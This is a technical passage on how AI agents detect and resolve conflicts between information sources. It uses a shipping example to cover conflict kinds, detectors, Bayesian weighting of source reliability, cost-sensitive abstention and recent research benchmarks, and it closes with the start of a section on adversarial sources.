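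The shipping agent faces a similar choice when an unknown website reports that a canal has closed. A sensible default is to assign the website a modest fixed reliability and lower it if the claim contradicts firm evidence from elsewhere. The agent should store that adjustment separately from the counts of verified outcomes and discard the adjustment after checking enough of the website's claims.

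## Detecting that two sources disagree

An agent has to notice a disagreement before it can weigh the sources behind it. Two claims conflict if they cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and under the same conditions. For example, "port A will accept the cargo" in the manual and "port B will accept the cargo" in the log conflict only if only one of the ports can accept it. Otherwise both may be true. The agent still has to choose a port, since the vessel can sail to only one, but it should not assume that one source is wrong.

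### Four kinds of apparent conflict

| Kind | Manual | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | Port A accepts refrigerated cargo this week | Port A refuses all refrigerated cargo this week |
| Change over time | Port A is open (March edition) | Port A closed on 2 June |
| Difference of scope | Port A accepts containers | Port A refused a cargo of grain |
| Difference of detail | Clearance at port A takes about two days | Clearance at port A took 47 hours |

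*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results of 458 web searches in much the same way. It counts differences of detail as no conflict and calls differences of scope "complementary information". It puts outdated information in its own class and divides real contradictions into conflicting opinions and misinformation. Only five searches fell under misinformation, although the researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement.

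The kind of conflict determines how the agent should update its reliability estimates. In a factual contradiction, at least one source is wrong, and a check may show which. Differences of scope or detail count against neither source. If the facts have changed over time, a source can be wrong now even though it was accurate when written, as with the March edition of the manual when the agent consults it in June. The agent usually needs to know what is true now, so it should score the manual on its current accuracy and not combine that with its accuracy when written in one count.

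Short extracts make it hard to tell the kinds of disagreement apart. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", and the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A log entry that reads "port A refused" without naming the cargo causes the same problem.

### Conflicts with no single right answer

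Sometimes the agent's records can't settle a conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases about 40 fictional people. In 193 cases, a preference depends on a situation that the question doesn't mention. In 121, a habit keeps changing without settling, and in 227, the sources disagree and nobody knows which has authority. The shipping agent would face the last kind if the manual banned refrigerated cargo at port A but someone at the terminal had once agreed by phone to take it.

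Because no single answer is correct, two language models graded each response out of 20 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the memories. The five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all averaged below 15, even when given every relevant memory. They were better at noticing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it, and every model was worst at asking for the missing information. The decision stage determines when the agent should decline to choose.

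An agent can also lose the evidence of a conflict before any detector runs. When four memory systems extracted memories from long dialogues, they preserved the full conflict in 46.2 to 91.7 per cent of cases, depending on the system. They often kept the topic but dropped the date, source or situation needed to understand the conflict.

### Comparing structured fields

The simplest detector stores each claim as a record with separate fields for the port, property, value, period, conditions and source. It then looks for two records with the same port and property, overlapping periods and conditions, and different values. The developer has to mark which properties can have only one value, such as whether a terminal is open or closed, because others, such as a list of ports that accept refrigerated cargo, can have many correct entries.

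Once the records exist, this comparison takes little effort and is repeatable. Its errors come mostly from filling in the fields and from deciding how different two values must be to count as a conflict. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, collected 331 facts that other parts of Wikipedia contradict. About 55 per cent of these conflicts were numerical, and 23 per cent were differences of a single unit, often in a year. Harmless rounding also caused false alarms. A single tolerance for all numbers would therefore either flag rounding or hide real errors, so each field needs its own. For example, an hour's difference in clearance time hardly matters, but a berth number that is off by one may send the vessel to the wrong place.

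A cruder detector, which searches for opposed words such as "open" and "closed", found only 18.1 per cent of the conflicts in TANGLE.

### Classifiers and models as judges

A natural language inference classifier reads two sentences and decides whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. *LegalWiz*, a 2025 framework for generating contradictory legal documents, is one of several works to note that the standard training sets for these classifiers consist of isolated sentence pairs and lack the complexity of real documents.

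Comparing every pair of documents also takes much more computation as documents are added. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three claims are considered together. Suppose the manual schedules a call at port A on Tuesday, the log schedules one at port B on Tuesday, and a third document limits the vessel to one call a day. No two of these claims contradict each other, but they can't all be true. Checking every group of three among 20 documents would take 1,140 comparisons.

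A language model can read all the documents at once and judge whether they contain a contradiction. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested this on 1,867 sets of documents, 62.5 per cent of which contained a contradiction written by a model. The most accurate judge was Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 95 per cent of the time, but it found only 57 per cent of the sets that had one. It caught 83 per cent of contradictions between two documents and about 45 per cent of those inside a single document. Two human experts recognised only 17 of 40 contradictions involving three documents, so either people miss these too or some of the examples weren't real contradictions. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

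Semnani and colleagues compared three methods on real Wikipedia facts, all using the older model GPT-4o. Their main measure is the chance that a system rates a contradicted fact as more suspect than a consistent one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The methods scored similarly, with 75.1 for an agent that searched repeatedly for evidence, 73.0 for a single judgement on 20 retrieved passages, and 72.2 for judging each passage separately. All three often confused different things with the same name. A shipping agent can reduce this mistake by storing port codes instead of names.

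### Surprise

A system that already holds a probability for each possible value can measure how unexpected a report is. Singh defines the surprise of a reported value as

surprise = −log₂(probability the agent gave to that value)

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to port A and 0.15 to port B. A report naming port A then carries 0.3 bits of surprise, and one naming port B carries 2.7 bits. A port that the agent has never considered starts at a probability of about 0.01, so a report naming it carries 6.6 bits.

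High surprise doesn't always mean conflict. If an agent considers four ports equally likely, the first report of any one of them has a surprise of 2 bits, although there is nothing for it to contradict. A better signal is the surprise minus the average surprise the agent expected, which is zero here because both are 2 bits. Surprise also compares a report with the agent's overall belief, not with another source. If the manual and the log have led the agent to give each of two ports a probability of 0.5, another report of either port has a surprise of only 1 bit, even though the sources still disagree. This does little harm in Singh's system, because Bayes' rule shifts the probabilities without a separate detector. An agent that tracks reliability still has to record which claim came from which source.

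### Conflicts that agents miss in ordinary work

Judges in the tests are asked directly about contradictions, but an agent doing other work has to notice them unprompted. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks and asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to report any warning signs. An agent working alone found both conflicting figures in 50.2 per cent of cases but flagged only 16.2 per cent. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to workers, the team found both figures in 68.7 per cent of cases but flagged only 13.2 per cent. Teams flagged the most conflicts, 24.2 per cent, when the lead could choose between reading and delegating.

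Most of the loss under compulsory delegation came when workers wrote their summaries, since a figure that looks normal in one document is easy to leave out. Even when both figures reached the lead agent, it flagged 72.2 per cent of conflicts if one worker had supplied both figures, but 17.1 per cent if they came from two workers. Part of that gap may be because a worker who reports both figures has already noticed the conflict. Still, an agent that assigns the manual to one worker and the log to another should require each to return its claim about the port in a fixed field.

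Other conflicts have to be inferred. Suppose the log records that port B handles refrigerated containers, and a later message mentions that fire has destroyed the terminal's power supply. The message does not deny the log entry, but it implies that the port may no longer be able to handle those containers. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday changes of this kind. The tests included questions about whether the old information still held, questions that wrongly assumed it did, and requests that depended on the new situation. The best model tested scored 55.2 per cent overall, and models often retrieved the newer message without acting on it. Comparing fields would also miss the port conflict unless the developer had written a rule linking power to refrigeration.

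### PRECEPT's six-signal detector

Shahmansoori combines several of these methods. For each pair of static and dynamic claims, six signals vote on whether they conflict, each with a confidence from 0 to 1.

| Signal | What it looks for | Raw weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation conflict | Different actions for the same conditions | 0.50 |
| Inference classifier | Contradictory sentences | 0.30 |
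| Semantic patterns | Contradictory keywords | 0.30 |
| Temporal analysis | Signs that a claim is out of date | 0.15 |
| Evidence strength | Past confirmations and failures | 0.15 |
| Language model's vote (optional) | The model's own judgement | 0.10 |

The software multiplies each conflict vote's confidence by its weight, adds the results and divides by 1.50, the sum of all the weights. A combined score of at least 0.30 counts as a conflict, as does any single conflict vote with a confidence of at least 0.60.

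| Votes for a conflict | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, at 0.60 | 0.04 | Conflict, by the single-signal rule |
| Recommendation conflict alone, at 0.59 | 0.20 | No conflict |
| Classifier and semantic patterns, both at 0.59 | 0.24 | No conflict |
| Recommendation conflict and classifier, both at 0.59 | 0.31 | Conflict, by the combined score |

A single conflict vote with a confidence of 0.60 or more is enough to declare a conflict, whatever the signal's weight. The weights therefore matter only when every conflict vote is below 0.60. The signals voting for a conflict must then hold more than half the total weight, since half the weight at a confidence of 0.60 gives exactly 0.30. No single signal holds that much weight. Shahmansoori argues that the recommendation signal does not dominate, because the classifier and semantic patterns together outweigh it by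 0.60 to 0.50, but that comparison is irrelevant when any conflict vote reaches 0.60.

The single-signal rule catches conflicts that only one method can detect, but it also raises more false alarms. If each signal wrongly reached 0.60 on 5 per cent of compatible pairs, and their errors were independent, at least one signal would do so on 26 per cent of those pairs. Two of the signals, a claim's age and its past failures, are reasons to doubt the claim but do not measure disagreement. An old manual page may agree with the log perfectly. A developer who keeps the rule should test each signal on labelled pairs and give it its own threshold. Without such a test, the developer cannot tell how many of the reported conflicts are real.

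### The cost of missed and false conflicts

If the agent misses a conflict, it follows one source without knowing that the other disagrees. If it sees a conflict between two compatible claims, it wastes a check, and it can make the reliability estimates less accurate if the software records a failure for one of the claims.

How often an alarm is false depends heavily on how common conflicts are. The results from Gokul and colleagues imply that Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly flagged about 4.9 per cent of the sets without a contradiction. That was a small problem in their test, where most sets had one. Conflicts are rarer in ordinary reference material: Semnani and colleagues checked 700 random Wikipedia facts, and people confirmed 23 of the 44 that their system flagged, which puts the rate at 3.3 per cent or more. Suppose that 33 of every 1,000 sets of documents contain a conflict, and that two of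 the judges tested, both using step-by-step reasoning, keep the same error rates:

| Result per 1,000 sets | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found | 19 | 7 |
| Conflicts missed | 14 | 26 |
| False alarms | 47 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 28% | 61% |

Claude 3 Sonnet's alarms, which were right 95 per cent of the time in the original test, would now be wrong more often than not. It would miss about 12 fewer conflicts than Llama but raise 43 more false alarms, so it would still be the better choice if a missed conflict does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed conflict delays a vessel by two days on average and a false alarm takes an hour to resolve, the ratio is 48. If each false alarm held the vessel in port for a day, the ratio would be only 2, and Llama would be better.

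The base rate of disagreement is much higher for port closures. If the manual and the log disagreed about half of them, 92 per cent of Claude 3 Sonnet's alarms would be real. The agent could reasonably act on an alarm about a closure, but it should confirm one about a customs form before changing anything.

### When to check

An agent can detect conflicts as it stores information by comparing each new claim with its existing memory, before the claim can affect later entries. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a memory system that retrieves the stored entries most similar to a new one and uses a language model to check whether they contradict it. MOSAIC found 33 of 50 errors planted in medical guidelines, while six other memory systems found between one and seven. However, MOSAIC ran on a newer model than the other systems,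 and the score did not penalise false alarms. About 60 per cent of MOSAIC's misses occurred because the conflicting entries were too dissimilar for the search to match them.

Storing new information is also the natural time to trace which existing entries it affects. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) points out that one new procedure can invalidate many individual log entries. The agent should mark those entries but keep them. MOSAIC can overwrite an old claim or reject a new one, and an agent that did this before checking the outcome would lose the evidence it needs to score its sources.

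A check run at retrieval covers only the claims relevant to the task. *AMA* (2026) describes a judge that compares retrieved memories with the user's latest input and sends contradictory ones for updating. PRECEPT's six-signal detector also runs at retrieval, but it compares static items only with dynamic ones. With ten of each, it checks 100 pairs instead of 190, and it would miss contradictions within a manual. PRECEPT separately checks for conflicts among the rules it has learned for single conditions. Any check run at retrieval misses a conflict if the search returns only one side of it.

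The check before acting can be the narrowest. Just before requesting a booking, the shipping agent can look up what each source lists for this closure, cargo and date, and compare the fields. This takes one lookup per source and catches conflicts that arose after the agent made its plan. The agent should always run this check before an expensive or irreversible action, even if the earlier checks found no conflict.

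## Deciding which report to act on

An agent that has found a real conflict needs a probability for each possible answer and a rule for acting on those probabilities. Many systems skip the probabilities and follow the source they rate most reliable. This often leads to the same choice, but it can lead to a worse one when there are more than two sources or when one mistake does more harm than another.

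### Weighing the reports

Let v be a possible answer, such as a port, and P(v) its prior probability. If the sources err independently, Bayes' rule gives:

P(v | all reports) ∝ P(v) × P(report 1 | v) × P(report 2 | v) × …

The agent calculates the right-hand side for every answer, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

When a question has two possible answers, a report from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds on the answer it gives by r/(1 − r). Suppose the manual has a reliability of 0.8 and lists port A, and the log has a reliability of 0.6 and lists port B. Port A gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and port B gets 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the ports were equally likely at the start, the odds are 4 to 1.5 in favour of port A, so port A has a probability of 0.73.

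With m possible answers, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight of a report is:

weight = r × (m − 1) / (1 − r)

With four equally likely ports, the same two reports give:

| Port | Named by | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manual | 12 | 0.65 |
| B | Log | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| C | Neither | 1 | 0.05 |
| D | Neither | 1 | 0.05 |

Port A is still 2.7 times as likely as port B, but there is now an 11 per cent chance that both sources are wrong.

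Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Two sources that are both wrong must agree if there is only one wrong answer, but if there are three, they will agree by chance only a third of the time. Suppose a website with a reliability of 0.6 also names port B. With two ports, the combined weight for port B is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is less than port A's 4. With four ports, it is 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25, which is more than port A's 12. If the website copied the log, however, its report would add no evidence.

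A report counts against the answer it names when its weight is below 1, which happens when r is less than 1/m. A report from a source that is right 40 per cent of the time is evidence against its answer when there are two ports, but evidence for it when there are four. With four ports, if the manual were right 20 per cent of the time and the log 10 per cent, their reports would have weights of 0.75 and 0.33. The agent should then try port C or D, although just following the more reliable source would lead it to choose port A.

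These weights assume that a source's errors are spread evenly, but many sources err in one direction. In their test on personal memory, Yang and colleagues used a table for each source showing how often it reports each answer when each answer is true. For example, if a person's planner tends to overstate exercise, a plan for frequent workouts is weak evidence of exercise, but a plan for none is strong evidence against it. Combining the sources through these tables answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 77.3 per cent for following the best single source for each question and about 69 per cent for majority voting. Majority voting did worst because several biased sources could outvote an accurate one.

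The researchers filled in the tables from 216 simulated people whose true answers they knew. With four possible answers, each table has 16 entries, far too many for the shipping agent to fill.

### When the cost of a mistake reverses the choice

Suppose that only ports A and B are possible, and that port A has a probability of 0.73 given the manual and the log. If port A turns the vessel away, the refrigerated cargo spoils, at a cost of $60,000. If port B turns the vessel away, a nearby warehouse can take the cargo for $20,000.

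| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Sail to port A | 0.27 × $60,000 = $16,400 |
| Sail to port B | 0.73 × $20,000 = $14,500 |
| Wait for port A to confirm, at a cost of $2,000 | $2,000 |

If the agent has to sail at once, it should choose port B, although port A is much more likely to accept. In general, if a mistake at port A costs L_A and one at port B costs L_B, the agent should sail to port A only if:

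P(A) > L_A / (L_A + L_B)

The threshold is 0.75. If the log's reliability were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the probability of port A would be 0.77 and the choice would change. An agent with only a few checks can't distinguish 0.55 from 0.6, so it should be wary of any choice that depends on the difference. Asking port A first is safer because it is the cheapest option at either reliability. Even if the port's reply were wrong one time in ten, the expected cost of asking would be only $5,100.

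### Taking the higher mean or drawing at random

The simplest rule is to follow the source with the higher posterior mean. It leads to the same choice as the full calculation when two sources conflict, both are better than chance, the answers start out equally likely, and all mistakes are equally bad.

This rule can leave the rejected source untested. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analyses this weakness in Bayesian agents that always take the option that currently looks best.

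Thompson sampling adds exploration. The agent draws a random value from each source's Beta distribution and follows the source with the higher value. Under Shahmansoori's priors of Beta(5, 5) for the manual and Beta(5, 3) for the log, the agent would have a 28.6 per cent chance of following the manual in the first conflict. If checks then showed the log right and the manual wrong in five conflicts in a row, that chance would fall to 0.7 per cent.

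Thompson sampling also favours sources the agent knows less about. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew a million samples from each of Beta(1, 1), Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100), all with a mean of 0.5. Beta(1, 1) had the highest draw 45.4 per cent of the time, Beta(10, 10) 29.1 per cent and Beta(100, 100) 25.5 per cent. They had previously written that a sampler in this state would choose uniformly at random.

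If the starting means were accurate, following the manual in 28.6 per cent of first conflicts would reduce the agent's accuracy from 62.5 to 58.9 per cent. If exactly one of two ports can accept the cargo, a booking at either port tests both sources, so this exploration lowers accuracy without providing extra information. Exploration is useful only when the result of following one source doesn't show whether the other was right, as when several ports might accept the cargo.

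Suppose that is the case, and the log is right 80 per cent of the time. A new edition of the manual is equally likely to be excellent (right 95 per cent of the time) or poor (25 per cent), so on average it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The agent tries the manual anyway, returning to the log at the first error and adopting the manual permanently after three successes in a row. During this trial it makes about 0.15 more mistakes on average than if it had followed the log. Afterwards it makes about 0.06 fewer mistakes per conflict, so by the third later conflict the trial has prevented more mistakes on average than it caused. A busy booking agent would reach that point in a few days, but the shipping agent would need several years, and the publisher might replace the manual before then.

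Thompson sampling also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so the agent is as likely to take a risk with a cargo of vaccines as with one of gravel. A developer should allow random draws only when a mistake would do little harm or the decision is easy to reverse, and have the agent minimize expected loss in all other decisions.

Shahmansoori's system uses the Beta estimates by default. It can instead compare dates when a static item is over 30 days old, compare the strength of the evidence when there are at least three observations, or look for outliers among the items from experience. Most manuals are over 30 days old, so the system may rarely use the Beta estimates to resolve conflicts that involve manuals.

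### Fixed orders of authority

A developer can also rank the types of source in advance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, describe a shared memory for teams of agents that settles conflicts about facts this way. The order, from highest to lowest, is the environment or an official record, a tool's observation, a verified file or other product of the work, and an agent's own inference. For each fact, the system follows these steps:

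1. Ignore any evidence with a confidence below 0.70, and request a new observation if none is left.
2. Keep only the evidence from the highest level available.
3. Accept the value if all of this evidence agrees.
4. If one source has contradicted itself, use its latest report.
5. If different sources conflict, make a fresh observation.

This order works well when the agent needs to know whether port A is open today. The terminal's reply outranks both the manual and any rule in the agent's log, and the agent asks again if two equally authoritative sources disagree. The order works less well when the agent can't reach the terminal. A verified manual would then outrank a rule the agent had inferred, even if the rule had been right in 20 closures and the manual in none. Confidence only determines whether evidence is admitted, so a tool's observation with confidence 0.70 outranks a verified file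 with confidence 0.99.

Liu and colleagues tested the order only as part of a group of checks on agents' goals, plans and facts. When they added the group, scores rose by 3.0 points on household tasks, 4.3 on web tasks and 9.3 on office tasks. They ran each version once, and any of the checks could have produced the gains.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) chooses between conflicting items by majority vote on three fixed criteria: which is newer, which has the more authoritative source and which has received better feedback. The stated reason is that the criteria are "rarely all wrong simultaneously", but a majority vote fails if just two are wrong. A new official edition of the manual would be chosen over the log because it is newer and more authoritative, even if the manual had a poor record.

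### A default that evidence can override

A fixed rule for choosing between sources can work well in one setting and badly in another. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show this for conflicts between a retrieved document and a language model's trained-in knowledge. They give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. If a share π of documents are right, always following the document scores 2π − 1 on average, which is 0.8 when π is 0.9 and −0.5 when π is 0.25. If the model's own knowledge is right 60 per cent of the time, always following it scores 0.2 on average. An agent that knows π can then follow the document when π is above 0.6 and the model's own knowledge otherwise.

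The agent can do better still by combining π with evidence about the particular question. Pham Van and Tran start with a program trained on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, and then adjust its probabilities for the setting where it will be used. If π₀ is the share of right documents in training, each answer that comes from the document changes as follows:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

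Suppose the program assigns the document's answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If half the documents are right in the new setting, the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to 0.82. If only a tenth are right, the probability falls to 0.33. The program gives its most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise gives no answer.

For the shipping agent, π would be the share of past conflicts in which the manual was right. The agent can count these conflicts directly, without assuming that the manual's errors are independent of the log's. It can also use the count to test that assumption. If the manual's overall reliability is 0.8, the log's is 0.6 and only two ports are possible, the manual should be right in 73 per cent of conflicts if the errors are independent. If the share is far higher or lower over many checks, the two sources' errors are probably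 related.

The size of a disagreement between a model and a document can't replace evidence about which is more reliable. AdaCAD, an earlier method, gives a document more influence the further the document moves the model from its original answer. Pham Van and Tran measured this influence for wrong documents and found it almost the same when the model's own answer was right (0.375) as when it was wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer unaided, a wrong document led it to a wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9 per cent when it read the document normally.

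Pham Van and Tran's system gathers better evidence by prompting the model six times to write down facts from memory and counting how often each fact appears, because facts the model has learned recur more consistently than guesses. They tested the system on GRACE, a set of questions for which they removed or altered facts in the documents without changing the questions. Scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, the system scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Its lead was largest when many documents were wrong and disappeared when nearly all were right.

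The researchers gave the system the true value of π, which a new agent would have to estimate. The system also performed worse on other data. On ClashEval, a test in which 89 per cent of documents contained altered information, the version built on a small Llama model scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and often declined to answer scored −9.5. The system had learned from database facts and was overconfident on ordinary passages, assigning an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18 per cent of the time. On a set of legal questions that the model mostly got wrong unaided, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and ordinary reading scored 11.4. The method helps little when one of the two sources provides almost no correct information.

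### Declining to choose

The threshold of one half is correct only when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a probability of 0.73 for port A, the agent should answer if c is 1 but decline if c is 4, because the threshold is then 0.8.

Yang and colleagues used a different signal, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. Their program declined to answer if the gap fell below a threshold they had set on separate data. It answered 78.3 per cent of questions and got 85.3 per cent of those right, compared with 80.3 per cent when it had to answer everything. These figures imply that it would have been right on roughly 62 per cent of the questions it skipped. Skipping them was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer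 did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one did good.

Language models were much worse at judging when to decline. The researchers asked each model for an answer and a yes-or-no judgement on whether it would rather skip the question. The best model answered 95.4 per cent of questions and got 71.0 per cent of those right, only one percentage point more than if it had answered them all. GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5 to 8 per cent of questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 never skipped one. If the software calculates the probabilities instead, a developer can set the threshold for skipping according to how serious a mistake would be, which a yes-or-no judgement doesn't allow.

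Declining to act on either report is useful only if the agent has a better option. The shipping agent can ask the port, wait for a reply or refer the conflict to a planner. It should always refer a conflict about authority, such as the one between a written ban and an exception agreed by phone, because it can't tell from a source's track record whether the exception is valid.

### Predicting reliability for each question

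A count of past successes gives a source the same reliability on every question of a given kind. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, instead predict reliability for each question. In their system, a central model can consult six other models, called advisors, or rely on its own answer. The central model's internal processing turns the question and each proposed answer into lists of numbers, q and a. The system then calculates a score for source k:

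score = wₖ · q + w_c · a + w₀

The weights wₖ reflect how well that source has done on similar questions, the weights w_c reflect signs of correctness in the answer itself, and w₀ is a constant.

The system learns the weights by Bayesian linear regression, which keeps a probability distribution over them. When a check shows whether an answer was right, the system sets s to +1 for right or −1 for wrong and updates its average estimate of the weights, m:

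new m = m + g × (s − predicted score)

g = Λ⁻¹x / (1 + xᵀΛ⁻¹x)

Here x combines the source's identity with q and a, and the matrix Λ⁻¹ describes the uncertainty about the weights. The gain, g, is large when the system has seen few similar cases and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so an early surprise moves the estimate more than a late one. The order of the checks doesn't affect the final estimate, so the system would adjust slowly if an advisor changed after a long record.

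The system converts the score into a reliability:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

Here μ is the predicted score, v is the uncertainty about it, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. Before any checks, μ is 0 and every source has a reliability of 0.5. A score of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.69 when v is 0.44, but only 0.62 when v is 3, because greater uncertainty pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

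The central model then attends less to the text of less reliable advisors. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer could not do it with a model available only as an online service.

The system also decides whether to consult the advisors at all. Let κ be the estimated probability that the central model's own answer is right, and T the reliability of the best advisor on this question. Let ρ be the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. Its expected accuracy with advice is:

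A(T) = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

The model consults the advisors if A(T) is at least κ. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, this means that T must reach a break-even level:

T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

If ρ is 0.85 and δ is 0.15, a model that is right 65 per cent of the time on its own should consult its best advisor when that advisor's reliability is at least 0.43. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.75. The system estimates ρ and δ from questions whose answers it has already checked.

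Feng and colleagues tested six central models on nine benchmarks. They replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the central model Qwen3-14B on the harder tasks, which covered general knowledge, science, reasoning and language:

| Method | 0% misleading | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
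| Plain consultation | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Majority vote of advisors | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Reliability estimates, always consulting | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90 | 83 | 76 | 61 | 21 |

Plain consultation did worse than no advice even when only a quarter of the answers were misleading. Reliability estimates helped a great deal, but an agent that always consulted still did much worse than no advice when every answer was misleading. Ranking the advisors shows which one to trust most, but even that one may not deserve trust. BaRe-Mem could ignore them all, which kept its score above 66.5 throughout. With each of the six central models, it scored 1.5 to 2.8 points above no advice when all the advice was misleading. The option to ignore advice made little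 difference on the easier tasks, because bad advice did less damage there.

The system improved clearly even when it checked fewer than 1 per cent of answers, or about 170 questions. The shipping agent, however, will never check nearly that many closures. The reliability estimates are also imperfect as probabilities. An advisor whose answers were nearly all wrong still had an estimated reliability near 0.2. This matters little for ranking advisors, but a developer should correct the estimates before using them in Bayes' rule.

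Another test compared BaRe-Mem with choosing agents by their past success counts. A lead agent assigned 6,404 small research questions to other agents, and could try another agent if a check rejected the first answer. With exact checks, BaRe-Mem completed 51.9 to 55.0 per cent of the overall tasks, depending on the lead model, which was 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more than using the counts. That gain may justify the added complexity for an agent with thousands of checks, but the shipping agent should keep the counts.

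### Testing experience before trusting it

The rules so far assume that an outcome shows whether a source was right. When the outcome depends mainly on something else, an agent can learn to trust experience that has no effect on it. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) found this problem in agents that manage investments, which retrieve lessons from earlier decisions and credit a lesson when a decision that used it earns money. But prices rise and fall regardless of the lesson. On three sets of real market data, a lesson's credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the market's performance, and of only −0.03 to 0.11 with the lesson's own contribution.

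To measure each lesson's contribution, MemTrial writes eight versions of each decision, using different combinations of four retrieved lessons. Each lesson appears in half of the versions. Once prices are known, the system calculates how each version would have performed. A lesson's contribution is the average result with it minus the average result without it. All eight versions are evaluated in the same market, so the market's general rise or fall cancels out.

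A lesson that helped in the past may not help again, so MemTrial also tests its estimates on new dates. Before each outcome, it predicts how much each retrieved lesson will contribute. Afterwards, it calculates the correlation between its predictions and the measured contributions. It acts on its estimates only if it has at least ten of these correlations and their average is significantly above zero:

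t = average correlation / (standard deviation / √n)

The system calculates the probability of a t at least this high if the predictions were worthless, and requires it to be below 5 per cent. For example, an average correlation of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5 fails after 10 dates but passes after 16. Until the estimates pass, the agent stays close to a safe default, which in the real markets was to divide the money equally among all assets.

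Wu and colleagues first tried the system in a simulation where they had planted useful, neutral and misleading lessons. The estimates passed in only 2 to 3 per cent of decisions when the lessons had no effect, and in up to 85 per cent when the effect was strong. The system earned more than each of the 14 alternatives.

In real markets, the estimates almost never passed the test on two of the three data sets. MemTrial therefore stayed within 2.2 per cent of the default's performance there, while the best of the other agents that learned from experience fell 15 to 38 per cent behind it. On the third data set, the estimates passed the test for about 15 per cent of decisions, but acting on them brought no gain. Most of MemTrial's advantage came from the default, since the other methods came within 1 per cent of MemTrial when Wu and colleagues gave them the same default. The experiment is therefore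 stronger evidence for having a safe default than for using this particular test.

The shipping agent has a similar problem in quiet months, when every port accepts cargo and any advice in the log appears to succeed. To find out whether the log adds anything to the manual, the agent should record what both recommend before each booking and compare them only where they differ. It could follow the manual by default until the log has proved better in at least ten conflicts, but this would take five to ten years. Such a strict rule makes sense only if wrongly abandoning the manual would do much more harm than keeping it too long. If the two mistakes are about equally serious, the agent should weigh the reports by Bayes' rule from the first conflict and ask the port whenever it can.

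## Convergence when one source is adversarial

The models and rules so far treat a source's errors as accidents. An adversarial source is one whose claims somebody has chosen to mislead the agent, and that person may know how the agent updates its estimates. Three things might then converge, or settle on the right value, as evidence accumulates:

- The reliability estimate converges if it approaches the true share of the source's claims that are correct.
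- The belief in a claim converges if its probability approaches 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false.
- The rate of mistakes converges if the agent's share of wrong choices falls to that of its best source.

An agent can achieve the first without the third, so an accurate reliability estimate doesn't guarantee good decisions.

### A source that always lies

An adversary is easiest to detect when it always lies and the agent checks every claim. If the agent starts with a Beta(5, 5) prior on the source's reliability, the posterior mean after n lies is 5/(10 + n).

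An agent can detect hostility faster by comparing how well an honest source and a hostile one would each explain the claims it receives. If honest sources are right 90 per cent of the time and hostile ones 10 per cent, a false claim is nine times as likely to come from a hostile source, so each one multiplies the odds of hostility by 9. An agent that starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the source is honest will put the odds of hostility at 81 to 99 after two false claims and 729 to 99 after three.

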